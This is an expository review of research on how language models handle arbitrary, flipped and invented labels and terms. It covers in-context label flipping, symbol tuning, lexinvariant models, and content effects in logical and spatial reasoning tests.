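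A second experiment used distinctions with no familiar name. Each example was a list of 16 numbers, labelled by whether a hidden weighted sum exceeded a threshold. The largest of OpenAI's Codex models beat guessing by 19 points, and the smaller ones by no more than 9. The models do seem to learn some new distinctions, although a standard statistical classifier did better than any of them. PaLM's size made little difference on this kind of task, so scale alone doesn't explain the ability.

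Models adopt a new set of answers much more easily than they learn when to use each one. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave models descriptions of animals with labels drawn at random from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". After eight examples, four models with up to eight billion parameters put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words, and less than 0.2% on "dog" when the description was of a dog. The models treated the words in the prompt as the available answers even though no rule linked them to the descriptions.

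The order and balance of the examples also matter. When all eight examples had the label "cat", accuracy on dogs fell to 12% or less in all six models Liu tested. One corrective example reversed the effect when placed last but did nothing when placed first. A tester who doesn't balance and shuffle the examples can mistake these effects for a failure to learn.

### Flipped labels and model size

Wei and colleagues flipped the labels in the examples but scored the models' answers against the original labels, so a model that follows the flip gets a low score. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with ordinary labels and 22.5% with every label flipped. Reversing all its original answers would have given 9.7%. Small models hardly changed their answers.

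The clearest contrast between arbitrary and flipped labels comes from text-curie-001, a mid-sized model, on film reviews. When answers that followed the examples were counted as correct, it scored 74 points higher with "foo" and "bar" than with flipped labels. The model could learn a new label such as "bar" from the examples, but they were not enough to override the usual meaning of "positive".

Wei and colleagues conclude that only large models can override a label's meaning. PaLM gives the best support for this, because its three versions had the same training data and differed only in size. Results from the other model families are less clear. With flipped labels, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell to chance but not below it. The paper classes this model as "small", despite its 175 billion parameters, because it behaves like the small models. On two of the tasks it was already at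 chance with ordinary labels, so it had no above-chance accuracy for the flip to reverse. Even small models followed the flip when sorting sentences into subjective and objective, and Wei and colleagues don't know why. Perhaps models associate "subjective" and "objective" with such sentences less strongly than they associate "positive" with praise.

Flan-PaLM is PaLM with instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. Its smallest version beat the untuned model by 9.6 points with arbitrary labels. When every label was flipped, however, no version followed the flipped labels enough to score below chance, whereas untuned PaLM's accuracy fell to 31%. Instruction tuning had apparently strengthened the model's reliance on the labels' usual meanings more than its ability to learn new ones.

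### An override rate that can only be zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, asked whether small open models can follow flipped labels. The study tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. It used eight datasets: two each for sentiment, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another, and one each for hate speech and news topics. Prompts had one, two, four or eight examples, and Krishna Kumar repeated each condition with five random selections.

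Three measures describe the answers:

- Truth alignment, or accuracy, is the share that match the true label.
- Prior alignment is the share that match what the same model answers without examples.
- Prompt alignment is the share that match the labelling rule in the examples.

The semantic override rate is the share of answers given under flipped examples that match both the true label and the flipped one. Krishna Kumar reports that it was zero in every condition and concludes that prompting cannot make models of this size override label meanings.

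Suppose a model labels ten new reviews after seeing examples with flipped labels. It gives the flipped label for six and the ordinary label for four, and without examples it would have got all ten right. Its truth alignment and prior alignment are both 40%, and its prompt alignment is 60%. To count toward the override rate, an answer to a positive review would have to be both "positive", the true label, and "negative", the flipped one. No answer can be both, so the override rate is 0%. It would also be 0% if the model had given the flipped label for all ten reviews or ignored the examples entirely.

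If y is the true label and φ(y) the flipped one, the rate counts answers equal to both y and φ(y). The flips in the study change every label, including in the three- and four-category tasks, where each label moves one place round a cycle. No answer can therefore equal both, so the rate is zero by definition and is not evidence about the models.

The accuracy figures are evidence. These are the results on SST-2, a set of film reviews:

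| Model | Accuracy, 8 ordinary examples | Accuracy, 1 flipped example | Accuracy, 8 flipped examples | Answers following the flip, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 91.9% | 78.5% | 37.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5% | 86.6% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 90.7% | 76.1% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 91.8% | 87.3% | 60.9% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 92.3% | 52.1% | 47.9% |
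| Gemma-3-1B | 84.2% | 84.0% | 66.9% | 33.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 90.7% | 87.0% | 81.6% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 93.1% | 90.1% | 63.0% | 37.0% |

The last column is 100% minus the accuracy with eight flipped examples, because there are only two labels and Krishna Kumar left out answers that matched neither. Every model shifted towards the flipped labels, and base Llama gave the flipped label more than half the time. None came close to switching completely, which would have put the last column at around 90%.

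Krishna Kumar tried at most eight examples, and accuracy was still falling at that point, while Wei and colleagues used 32 for a two-category task. Krishna Kumar's prompts also kept an ordinary instruction to classify the review as positive or negative, which contradicts the flipped examples. Wei and colleagues used only pairs of inputs and outputs. A model that obeys the instruction over the examples may still be able to follow flipped labels.

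The news task gives better support for Krishna Kumar's conclusion. It rotated four topic labels, so "world" became "sports", "sports" became "business", and so on. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the shifted label 20.8% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, the true label 43.9% of the time, and neither in the remaining 35% of its answers. The examples had disrupted the model's use of the old labels without teaching it the new rule, although eight examples provide only about two per topic.

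Krishna Kumar also argues that correct examples only refine the answers a model would have given without them. The SST-2 results fit this claim, since 89.8% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers after eight correct examples matched its answers without any. The change on pairs of questions from the website Quora is hard to describe as refinement, because only 34.9% of the answers stayed the same and accuracy rose from 40.6% to 78.4%.

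### When learning and meaning cancel out

An accuracy near 50% under flipped labels could mean that a model learned nothing and is guessing, or that it learned the new rule but the labels' old meanings influence its answers equally strongly in the opposite direction. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, distinguished between these possibilities in three base models of three to four billion parameters.

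They ran each prompt with its natural labels, such as "animal" and "food", and again with the labels exchanged. For each version they calculated a margin, the log-probability of the label that fits the examples minus that of the other label. If M is the margin with natural labels and M′ the margin with flipped ones, then

R = (M + M′)/2 and P = (M − M′)/2.

R is the part of the preference that follows the examples, and P is the part that follows the meaning of the label. The two parts add up when the labels are natural, so M = R + P, and oppose each other when the labels are flipped, so M′ = R − P.

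Across the three models, R was between 2.7 and 2.9 and P between 2.2 and 2.7. For Llama-3.2-3B, R was about 2.7 and P about 2.2, so its margin with natural labels was 4.9, or odds of more than 100 to 1 for the right answer. With flipped labels, the margin was about 0.5, or odds of less than 2 to 1. The examples had a large effect in both cases, but accuracy under flipped labels would barely show it. The same may be true of the models in Krishna Kumar's study, which were similar in size, though most were instruction-tuned.

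Gao and Gao also traced how the examples affect the answer. As the model processes the prompt, it stores at each label the category of the text just before it. When it reaches the new text, later parts of the network find the stored categories that match and copy the labels attached to them. Gao and Gao tested this by transplanting internal values between prompts that differed in a single sentence or label, and the answer changed as expected. The label's ordinary meaning affects the answer by a different route. In one model family from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the components that suppress this meaning had a stronger effect on it where the model did better on flipped labels.

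These two competing influences can explain results that seem to conflict. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports severe difficulty when "yes" and "no" were swapped on a question about whether a series of steps leads back to the start, and much better results after further training. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with as few as 1.2 billion parameters learned flipped labels on one group of tasks. A model can do worse with flipped labels and still have partly learned them. How well it learns them depends on how strongly the task evokes the usual meaning, so a single size threshold for all tasks looks unlikely.

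### Larger models and reasoning models

The largest models that Wei and colleagues tested date from 2022, and Krishna Kumar, Liu, and Gao and Gao all tested only models with 12 billion parameters or fewer. Their results do not show how current frontier models and reasoning models handle flipped labels.

Related evidence comes from models that process images. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on pictures that contradict what training would lead a model to expect. In the two models whose answer probabilities it examined, sixteen examples greatly raised the probability of the correct answer on such pictures and had little effect on ordinary pictures. Examples can evidently overcome a strong expectation about what a picture shows, but the labels kept their usual meanings, so this was not a test of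 flipped labels.

A reasoning model could in principle write down that the labels appear reversed and then apply the reversal, which should make flipped labels easy. It could also treat the examples as mistaken and go back to the ordinary meanings, which would be reasonable if the instruction were to "classify the sentiment". A flipped-label score for such a model may therefore depend on whether it treats the reversal as intended, unless the prompt specifies that the examples define the labels. Arbitrary labels mostly avoid this problem because a label such as "bar" has no ordinary meaning in the task.

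## Symbol tuning and other ways of training models on arbitrary words

Jerry Wei and colleagues had found that instruction tuning made PaLM rely more on the usual meanings of labels. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested whether a different kind of training could reduce that reliance. They further trained Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, on classification tasks with arbitrary labels.

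They reasoned that an instruction-tuning prompt usually identifies the task twice, once in the instruction and again in label names such as "positive". A model can then answer correctly without using the examples. Symbol tuning removes the instruction and the meaningful labels, so only the examples show what the task is.

### Training on labels that keep changing

To build a training prompt, Wei and colleagues picked one of 22 public datasets for tasks such as sentiment, paraphrase and topic classification. They took 2 to 10 examples from each category and gave each category a label from a pool of about 30,000 integers, letter combinations and English words. The model then had to predict the label of a further text. Labels stayed the same within a prompt but changed between prompts. Positive film reviews might have the label "4093" in one prompt and "lamp" in another, so memorising what a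 label meant did not help.

The test used eleven datasets that were in neither round of tuning, with four examples per category. The arbitrary labels came from about 270,000 symbols that the model had not seen during symbol tuning. The table gives average accuracy in percent for three sizes of Flan-PaLM. Guessing would score 42.4%.

| Model | Ordinary labels, with instruction | Ordinary labels, no instruction | Arbitrary labels, with instruction | Arbitrary labels, no instruction |
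|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before | 63.9 | 61.6 | 42.4 | 44.2 |
| 8B, after | 57.6 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 52.8 |
| 62B, before | 74.3 | 70.0 | 57.0 | 50.5 |
| 62B, after | 75.5 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 60.3 |
| 540B, before | 82.2 | 77.4 | 70.7 | 58.1 |
| 540B, after | 84.4 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 63.6 |

When the prompt included an instruction, symbol tuning removed most of the drop under renaming in the two larger models. The drop shrank from 17.3 to 4.1 points for the 62B model and from 11.5 to 4.4 for the 540B model. Without an instruction, it shrank less, from 19.5 to 10.5 points for the 62B model and from 19.3 to 15.2 for the 540B model.

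An instruction such as "determine its stance on feminism" specifies which distinction to draw, so the model only has to learn the names. Symbol tuning therefore apparently helped more with new names than with new distinctions. The remaining drop isn't all lexical anchoring, though, because four examples per category may fit several distinctions equally well.

The change in accuracy also varied widely between tasks. In the hardest setting, two tasks account for nearly all of the 540B model's average gain of 5.5 points. Accuracy rose from 62% to 92% on spotting complaints in tweets and from 66% to 94% on spotting legal sentences that overrule an earlier decision, but fell from 77% to 60% on telling subjective from objective sentences.

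### Was it the arbitrary labels?

Any further training might have improved the scores, so Wei and colleagues gave the same models an equal number of extra steps of ordinary instruction tuning. On tests with arbitrary labels and no instructions, this raised the 62B model's score from 50.5% to 54.3%, while symbol tuning raised it to 60.3%.

The researchers also tried symbol tuning with a random symbol for each example, which left no rule to learn. These models did no better with arbitrary labels than models without symbol tuning. Exposure to arbitrary labels therefore isn't enough to produce the gains, and the model has to practise finding a rule.

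Symbol tuning also helped with problems that have no category labels, though the training texts contained no such problems. In list-function problems, the prompt contains lists before and after a change, such as removing the last element, and the model has to apply the same change to a new list. Symbol tuning raised accuracy on these by 18.2 points for the 8B model, 11.1 for the 62B and 3.6 for the 540B. On "Turing concepts", which are similar problems with strings of 0s and 1s, the gains were 15.3, 15.3 and 4.7 points.

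A second 62B model, which had seen more text in its original training, gained 15.5 points in list-function accuracy after symbol tuning, but it gained 10.3 points from extra instruction tuning alone. The other three models gained 3.9 points or less from extra instruction tuning.

### Why the smallest model got worse

The 8B model's drop under renaming almost disappeared, partly because its scores with ordinary labels fell. Without an instruction, the drop shrank from 17.4 points to 1.5. Better results with arbitrary labels accounted for 8.6 points of that reduction, and worse results with ordinary labels accounted for the other 7.3, a decline that a tester who reported only the drop would miss.

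Wei and colleagues suggest that the small model had begun to treat every label as arbitrary, even one whose meaning would have helped. Their comparison of label types supports this. They repeated the training with only integers, only letter combinations or only words as labels, with these results for the 8B model:

| Labels used in symbol tuning | Arbitrary labels, no instruction | Ordinary labels, no instruction | Flipped labels |
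|---|---|---|---|
| No symbol tuning | 44.2 | 61.6 | 26.5 |
| Integers | 53.5 | 65.5 | 33.3 |
| Letter combinations | 54.7 | 61.8 | 34.3 |
| Words | 54.9 | 56.6 | 54.8 |

All three kinds of label taught the model to use arbitrary labels about equally well. Only training on words greatly improved its results with flipped labels, such as "negative" for praise, and only that training worsened its results with ordinary labels. When "lamp" stands for praise, the model has to learn to ignore what the word means, which it doesn't have to do with "4093". Ignoring a word's meaning helps when labels are flipped but hurts when they have their usual meaning.

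The trade-off can be avoided. After training on words alone, the 62B model's accuracy rose from 23.8% to 54.2% with flipped labels and from 70.0% to 73.4% with ordinary labels and no instruction. The larger model evidently still used labels' meanings when they matched the examples.

The size of the 8B model's loss is also somewhat uncertain. With ordinary labels and an instruction, it lost 6.3 points, but extra instruction tuning alone lowered its score by 4.0 points. Without an instruction, extra instruction tuning lowered its score by only 0.3 points, so the arbitrary labels probably caused the loss in that setting.

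### Flipped labels after symbol tuning

Wei and colleagues tested flipped labels on the six test tasks with two categories, counting an answer as correct if it followed the flip. Before symbol tuning, the 8B, 62B and 540B models scored 26.5%, 23.8% and 20.7%, so they mostly gave the label with the usual meaning. Symbol tuning added 26.5, 33.7 and 34.0 points, while extra instruction tuning changed the scores by 1.5 points at most. The training had not included flipped labels.

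Even after these gains, the averages were only 53.0%, 57.5% and 54.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models had lost their strong preference for the usual meaning without reliably adopting the new one. Accuracy varied by task and was well above chance on overruling, complaints and subjectivity. On the other tasks, the examples and the old meaning may again have cancelled each other out.

The results suggest that models depend on words partly because their training never required anything else. The largest changes came within 1,000 to 2,000 steps of symbol tuning, whereas the 8B and 62B models' original instruction tuning had taken 40,000. Such brief training probably brought out an existing ability more than it created a new one. A related pattern appears in planning, where a model fine-tuned on problems with ordinary names fails on renamed ones. But the near-chance results with flipped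 labels show that practice with arbitrary labels doesn't fully remove the dependence on words.

*Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning* (2025) applies symbol tuning to spoken requests. To prepare a model for tasks with new categories, it replaces category names with "alpha", "beta" and so on. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* reuses the eleven datasets used to test symbol tuning to study fine-tuning that keeps worked examples in the prompt.

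### A language model with no fixed words

Symbol tuning makes the labels arbitrary but leaves the texts in ordinary English. Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, made every token arbitrary. A lexinvariant model gives a text the same probability however its tokens are renamed:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ)) for every renaming π of the vocabulary.

If the tokens are letters, "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" must be equally probable, because the second is the first with its letters consistently replaced.

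An ordinary model learns an embedding, a fixed list of numbers, for each token. Huang and colleagues instead drew new random embeddings for every training sequence. A token keeps its embedding within a sequence, so the model can detect when the token recurs, but what it learns about that embedding is useless in the next sequence. The equation holds only on average over all possible draws, so a single draw can still affect a prediction.

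Such a model can still predict language, because the pattern of repetitions gradually reveals which token is which. Suppose a language has only two sentences, "ababab" and "babbbb". After "aba", an ordinary model can predict "b" with certainty. A lexinvariant model gives "a" and "b" equal probability, because the text could be "ababab" or "babbbb" with its letters swapped ("abaaaa"). If the next letter is "b", only "ababab" fits, and from then on the model can predict as well as the ordinary one.

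Huang and colleagues proved that this works for any language if the text is long enough. They considered an ideal model that weights every possible renaming by how well it fits the text so far. With high probability, the average difference between its predictions and the true ones falls below ε once the text is longer than about d/ε⁴ tokens, where d is the vocabulary size and logarithmic factors are ignored. Halving ε therefore makes the text length needed for this guarantee about sixteen times greater.

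They then trained a model with 150 million parameters on sequences of 512 characters. By the end of a sequence, its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely characters it was choosing among) was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model. The gap closed faster on program code, which is more regular than prose. It closed much more slowly with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, because few of those tokens occur more than once in a sequence of 512.

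To test whether the model was working out the renaming, Huang and colleagues trained a small network to predict the original letters from the model's internal values. Near the end of a sequence, this network recovered the letter substitutions with 99.6% precision. When "z" replaced "b", as in "Joe's zat was taken off zy wind", the model first narrowed "z" down to a few letters, including "b", "h" and "c", then settled on "b" as more words appeared.

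The lexinvariant model can't depend on particular words, but it predicts English by recovering the familiar text behind the renamed one (re-identification). A model that did this perfectly would score as well on renamed text as on the original, even if it could reason only about familiar material.

The training also helped the model handle symbols with no familiar meaning. In a lookup task, the prompt gives pairs such as "A→2, C→4" and the model must complete "C→". With random symbols from the 32,000-token vocabulary, the lexinvariant model trained on a broad mixture of text scored 92.1% and the ordinary model 21.5%. On a harder task, rearranging symbols as in the examples, they scored 55.6% and 22.8%.

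A fully lexinvariant model can't use what it knows about a word until it has identified the word from context, so Huang and colleagues consider full lexinvariance unsuitable for practical use. They also tried a compromise in which each token had a 20% chance of getting a random embedding in a given sequence. The benefit was modest, as the change was 25% more likely to help than to harm on a varied set of language tasks.

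### Making only the variables interchangeable

Formal languages allow a more selective approach because it is clear which symbols are only names, such as the letters that stand for propositions in a logical formula. Işık and colleagues gave each of these letters a two-part embedding. The first part is learned and shared by all the letters, and it identifies them as propositions. The second part is random and changes throughout training, so it only distinguishes one letter from another. Operators such as "and" have ordinary learned embeddings.

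Işık and colleagues tested this design on linear temporal logic, which describes what must be true at different times. The model receives a formula and has to produce a sequence of events that satisfies it. In one experiment, they renamed the propositions in the training data so that the propositions' first appearances in the answer always came in the same order. This didn't change the logic of any problem, but an ordinary transformer trained on the renamed data solved only 34.1% of the normal test problems, compared with 98.2% after training on the original data.

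This is more direct evidence than symbol tuning that training can cause dependence on names, because the architecture and the logical content were the same in both cases and only a regularity in the names differed. The two-part embeddings raised the accuracy of models trained on the renamed data to 95.9%. Shuffling the names at random during training did slightly better, at 98.0%, so ordinary transformers don't necessarily need a new design to overcome the problem.

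The two-part embeddings have a clearer advantage when a problem has more propositions than the model saw in training, because new random parts are always available. They add about 13% to training time. The larger drawbacks are that the model must be trained from scratch and that someone has to specify which symbols are interchangeable. Işık and colleagues don't recommend the method for natural language. Even in a program, the names "electricity bill" and "water bill" may be interchangeable to the computer but still useful to a reader.

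Random embeddings encourage a model to ignore names, but Işık and Li's design guarantees that it will, by processing a separate copy of the input for each interchangeable symbol. The design was also more accurate on propositional logic, where the model has to find truth values that satisfy a formula. After training on problems with at most five propositions, it scored 95.1% on problems with up to ten, while the two-part embeddings had scored 77.7%. On temporal logic, Işık and Li found little difference between the methods, probably because the main difficulty there is reasoning about time.

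The guarantee requires more computation as the number of symbols grows, since each one needs its own copy. Ten symbols are manageable, but a program with hundreds of local variables would be impractical. The model also can't introduce a variable that is absent from the input, which rules out most program writing. An existing transformer can be converted, with some loss of accuracy. On temporal logic with five propositions, one model's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 94.8% after conversion and one further pass through the training data, but it could now handle ten propositions, with 92.4% accuracy.

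Işık and Li also tested GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, with moderate reasoning. It solved 99.7% of the propositional problems in the standard test. But its alpha-covariance, which is 1 when renaming never changes the underlying answer, was 0.43 for formulas with three propositions and 0.01 for those with five. A model can have high accuracy and low alpha-covariance because most formulas have several solutions. For "a or b", a model might answer that a is true. Swapping the names gives "b or a", and a solver that used only structure would then answer that b is true. A model that still chooses a is also right, but its choice depends on the name. Some of the variation may instead come from randomness in GPT-5.2's answers.

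### Algebra with letters that change meaning

In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on arbitrary symbols without changing the transformer's design. The training data described groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two members, such as the hours on a clock under addition. Each sequence contains up to 200 facts such as "kb = i", and the model has to complete the next one. The letters stand for different members in every sequence, so a letter's meaning depends entirely on the facts around it.

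The model's accuracy was nearly perfect, both on eight-member groups that were absent from training and when neither the fact it needed nor that fact's mirror image ("bk" for "kb") appeared in the sequence. The model failed on magmas, sets whose combining rule need not obey any law. That failure is weak evidence about the model's ability, because without laws the known facts generally don't determine a missing one.

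Todd and colleagues identified several methods by which the model found its answers. One, cancellation, relies on the law that combining a member with two different members always gives two different results. Suppose a group consists of p, q and r, and the sequence contains "qp = q" and "qr = p". Then "qq" can't be q or p, so it must be r. With 50 facts in the sequence, the model got 97% of such problems right. It got only 60% right when it had to chain several facts together using associativity, the law that (xy)z equals x(yz).

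Models trained on arithmetic with fixed symbols typically solve it by storing properties of each number in its embedding, often as periodic patterns. The changing letters made that impossible, and the model learned to use relations between facts instead. This supports the view that what training requires affects both how much a model depends on names and which method it learns.

Those methods did not depend on names, but they were still not fully reliable. Copying an earlier fact or its mirror image is enough to solve about 80% of the training problems, and a single component of the network does most of this copying. This component can promote the mirrored answer even in groups where "kb" and "bk" differ, and where that answer is therefore wrong regardless of which letters are used.

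## Logical and spatial reasoning with invented terms

Logic is unusually well suited to renaming tests because validity depends only on form. Judging whether a syllogism (two premises and a conclusion) is valid never requires knowledge of the world, and such knowledge can hurt as much as it helps.

Take the form "All A are B. Some B are C. So some A are C." It is invalid, because the Bs that are C may all be something other than A. Here it is in three versions:

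| Conclusion | Argument | Correct answer | Answer that everyday knowledge suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | All roses are flowers. Some flowers are red. So some roses are red. | Invalid | Valid |
| Unbelievable | All roses are flowers. Some flowers are tulips. So some roses are tulips. | Invalid | Invalid |
| Nonce terms | All daxes are wugs. Some wugs are blicks. So some daxes are blicks. | Invalid | Neither |

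Someone who judges the conclusion instead of the argument gets the first version wrong and the second right. The effect reverses with a valid form. "All roses are flowers. All flowers are animals. So all roses are animals" is valid, but knowing that roses aren't animals makes it look invalid.

Renaming can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on which arguments the test contains. Suppose a solver ignores the premises and calls an argument valid whenever its conclusion is believable, and invalid otherwise. It scores 100% on arguments where believability matches validity and 0% where they conflict, so it scores 50% on an even mixture. With nonce terms it has to guess, which also gives 50%. Its score doesn't drop under renaming, even though it uses no logic. To detect such a solver, a tester has to report scores for the two kinds of argument separately.

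### Belief and logic in models and people

Psychologists call the influence of a problem's subject matter on reasoning a content effect. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested for it by giving the same problems to people and to five language models: DeepMind's Chinchilla, three versions of Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems in case the models had memorised the classic ones. Each of the three tasks had a version with nonce words.

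The easiest task was to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". The second completion follows from the premise, even though the first is true in reality. People and models nearly always chose correctly, and content had no detectable effect on their accuracy. Nonce words also made little difference.

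Syllogisms were harder, and the believability of the conclusion had a large effect. People and all five models were more accurate when it pointed to the right answer. Most of the effect came from believable conclusions, which people and models tended to accept whether or not they followed from the premises. Unbelievable conclusions made them somewhat more likely to answer "invalid", but most of them were then more sensitive to whether the argument was valid. Evans and colleagues had found the same asymmetry in an earlier experiment, in which people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

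With nonce words, people and models leaned slightly towards "valid" but were still somewhat sensitive to the logic. On invalid arguments, they were therefore more accurate with nonce terms than with believable conclusions, but less accurate than with unbelievable ones. Nonce syllogisms also aren't a perfectly neutral baseline, because a tendency to answer "valid" by itself raises accuracy on the valid ones.

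The third task was the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must say which ones to turn over to check a rule. The visible sides read D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a D must have a 3 on its reverse. The correct choices are D, which might not have a 3 on its reverse, and 7, which might have a D. Most people choose D and 3, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule.

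People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older and the cards read "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". They check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old. The original card task has the same structure, so people's worse performance on it is in effect a large drop under renaming. Training doesn't remove the difficulty, since even academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the arbitrary versions in one study. Realistic rules don't always help, though. Several experiments found poor performance with rules that seemed plausible.

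In Lampinen and colleagues' Wason experiment, people and three of the models showed a clear advantage with realistic rules, and the other two models showed a marginal one. Some models did better with nonce nouns than with arbitrary rules, but realistic rules were generally easiest. The comparison with nonce nouns is less controlled than the one for syllogisms, because putting nonce words into a Wason problem also changed the inferences it required.

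The journal version, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), puts more weight on the differences between people and models. On the Wason task, people did much worse than the large models and made different mistakes. Overall, people were not reliably better than chance, although those who took longest to answer did better, mainly on the realistic rules. People and models do share the direction of the content effect. The evidence for this is strongest on syllogisms, where the particular problems that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, even after allowing for believability.

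A model that reasons less well about daxes than about roses may depend on familiar content, but so do people who can reason. A drop under renaming therefore doesn't by itself show that a model can't reason. All five models are several generations old, so the size of their content effects is weak evidence about current models.

### Chains of inference in invented worlds

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, extended the same comparison from one-step syllogisms to longer proofs. Their test generator, PrOntoQA, generates a small ontology (a hierarchy of categories and their properties) and a true-or-false question about an individual. The ontology can match the real world, contradict it, or be fictional, with categories such as "wumpus". Saparov and He found that models could usually make individual deductions correctly, even in fictional ontologies. The models had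 more trouble planning a proof when several next steps were valid, and unfamiliar names alone don't explain this difficulty.

Such tests often generate nonce words with a Markov chain, which builds a word letter by letter, choosing each letter according to how often it follows the previous ones in a sample of real words. After "th", for example, it will often choose "e" and never "q". *DERELAB* describes a refined version with separate statistics for the beginning, middle and end of a word, since "ng" can end an English word but not begin one. This version also leaves a small chance for combinations absent from the sample and can choose an ending that makes the word look like a noun or an adjective.

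*DecompSR*, a test of spatial reasoning (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), generates invented words using letter statistics from *Pride and Prejudice*. It keeps only seven-letter words at least two single-letter changes away from every word in a spelling dictionary, which would exclude "spurrow" because it is one letter away from "sparrow". Neither procedure guarantees that an invented word won't contain a familiar one. *DERELAB* includes "Atool" as an example of an invented kind of tool.

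### Rules with exceptions

Ordinary reasoning often uses rules that have exceptions. Birds generally fly, for example, but someone who learns that a bird is a penguin should withdraw the conclusion that it flies. Logicians call such reasoning defeasible. *DERELAB* tests language models on it, using nonce names for the categories.

Suppose that a kitylu is a kind of deraw, a deraw is a kind of tool, and tools are made of titanium. Is a kitylu made of titanium? The answer is yes, because the property passes down the hierarchy. If an update then states that deraws are not made of titanium, the answer becomes no. A further update that kitylus are made of titanium changes the answer back to yes, because more specific information overrides more general information. An update about a kind of tool on a separate branch should not affect the answer.

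The main test contains 900 such conversations with 18,390 questions. The categories form a single line in some conversations and a branching tree in others. A third group uses chains of default rules about properties, such as "red objects are generally cubic", and sometimes two sources of different reliability contradict each other. A program computes the correct answer after every update, and the models must reply with only "yes", "no" or "unknown".

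GPT-5.1, in a standard configuration, answered 96.6% of the questions about small trees correctly and 80.3% of those about large ones. On the default rules it managed 64.3% and 55.1%. Such scores show how hard the tasks are with nonce names, but only a comparison with real names can show whether the names are part of the difficulty. *DERELAB* reports one for seven models, with the hierarchy, properties and updates held fixed and only the names changed, for example to "mandolin" and "concert guitar". Averaged over the seven models, the results are:

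| Task | Questions | Nonce names | Real names | Models that did better with real names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default rules | 385 | 57.8% | 56.7% | 2 of 7 |
| Single line of categories | 86 | 78.2% | 77.4% | 2 of 7 |
| Branching tree | 1,072 | 68.8% | 79.8% | 7 of 7 |

The paper concludes that names make no reliable difference and that unfamiliar words do not explain its results. That seems fair for the first two tasks but too strong for the third, the tree test. This test had by far the most questions, and renaming lowered scores by an average of 11 points, ranging from 2 for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on to 24 for Gemma-4-12B. The seven models answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than seven independent experiments would be, but it is hard to dismiss.

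One possible reason invented names make trees harder is that a tree requires the model to keep many categories apart, and "mandolin" and "concert guitar" are easier to tell apart than two invented words. Real names may also hint at which categories belong together, and invented names remove that information. Neither explanation would mean that the model hasn't grasped how inheritance works.

The models still favored their earlier answers when everyday beliefs about the categories were removed. The researchers took cases where a model had last answered "yes" and compared updates that supported this answer with updates that should have overturned it. On the default rules, GPT-5.1 was right after 97.0% of the supporting updates and 3.5% of the overturning ones. The paper calls this confirmation bias. It resembles the content effect in syllogisms, except that the interfering belief is one the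 model has just formed from the prompt.

When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its accuracy after overturning updates rose from 30.7% to 87.3%, while its accuracy after supporting updates fell from 97.6% to 88.1%. GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, was right after only 20.3% of overturning updates to default rules. It kept its first answer to the end in only 2% of the cases where the correct answer had changed, so it may often have switched to "unknown". *DERELAB* has no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether people would revise their answers more readily.

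### When the invented words are the relations

The nonce words in these tests mostly name things or categories, but McPheat and colleagues also replaced the words for spatial relations. Each of their stories places objects on a grid, one sentence at a time, and ends with a question about where one object lies relative to another. The answer is one of eight directions. For example, if A is above B and B is left of C, then A is to the upper left of C. The path through the grid never visits the same point twice, so a five-step question requires five sentences. When given correct formal translations, a conventional logic program solved every problem, which confirms that the stories contain enough information.

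Replacing the objects' names with nonce words, city names or first names made little difference to GPT-4o or o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Replacing the directions had a severe effect:

| Steps | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, nonce directions | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, nonce directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
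| 10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

GPT-4o's score on one-step questions fell by 62 points, and o4-mini's fell by 48. On questions with two or more steps, GPT-4o did no better than guessing. McPheat and colleagues conclude that the models cannot systematically understand and combine the new terms.

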